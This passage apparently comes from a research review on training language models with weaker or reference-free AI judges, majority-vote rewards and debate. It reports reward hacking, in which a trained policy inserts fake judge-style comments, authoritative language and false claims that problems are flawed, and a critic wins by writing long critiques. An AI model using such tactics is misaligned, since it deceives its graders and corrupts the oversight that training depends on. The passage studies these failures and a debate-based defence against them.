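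The clearest test comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded without a reference and solved 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level. With the judge alone, it peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the judge. With an answer checker as the reward, it reached 77.3%, so training with the judge alone produced more than half of the improvement that the checker did.

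The policy's accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, along with authoritative language and claims that the problem was flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained the false comments.

To counter this, Kenton and colleagues had the same model also play a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. With this debate, the policy peaked at 74.7% accuracy and stayed accurate for much longer. They had to limit critiques to 150 words because, in early trials, the critic learned to win with long critiques whether or not the solution was wrong. The result therefore depends on the balance between solver and critic as well as on the judge.

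The integration experiment by Simonds and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since the model improved by judging its own solutions, without a more capable grader. In both studies, a judge that fails to solve a problem may still spot a mistake in a finished solution. The policy may also learn methods from problems that the judge grades correctly and use them on problems that the judge would get wrong. Neither study distinguishes between these two explanations.

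A policy can even surpass the majority vote it started with. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for matching the majority vote among its own answers, and recomputed the vote throughout training. On one set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average single-answer accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. As the policy improved, its votes became more accurate, which improved the rewards.

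Zuo and colleagues also explain why a wrong vote does limited harm. On a harder set of problems, the vote was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differ from the wrong vote and so correctly receive no reward. That is only slightly above the roughly 87% that a grader would have scored by rejecting every answer, since the model solved only about 13% of these problems. Some of the improvement may also have come from shorter answers, because answers that hit the length limit were cut off. On another test, the model's answers became 44–73% shorter during training.

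He et al. give further reason to doubt that the improvement comes from correct verdicts. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 32 problems for which its majority vote was almost always wrong, and its accuracy on two other sets of problems still rose. Rewarding wrong answers had apparently strengthened reasoning habits that worked on other problems. Training remained stable with 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the vote.

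### Small policies that did not improve

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found no such progress on grade-school mathematics. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight reference-free judges, in 12 combinations. No combination gained more than 4 points on new problems at any stage, averaged over its runs, although the judges accepted more and more answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when the reward was correct verdicts, so the judges had prevented a real improvement. The smaller policy had no clear gain even with correct verdicts.

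One judge was smaller than its policy and solved 58.5% of the problems. The policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 46.5% after 150 steps. With OLMo-2 1B as the judge, the smaller policy fell from 33% to 2%. A judge's errors can therefore make a policy much less accurate than it was before training, even if they don't set a fixed upper limit on its accuracy. Across the 12 combinations, policies exploited a judge less when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training.

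These results probably differ from those of Google DeepMind's experiment for several reasons. Wang's judges gave a one-word verdict with no reasoning, and the policies had at most 256 tokens for a solution. DeepMind's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoned through each solution and voted eight times, and the policy had much more ability for training to bring out. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to exploit the judge sooner.
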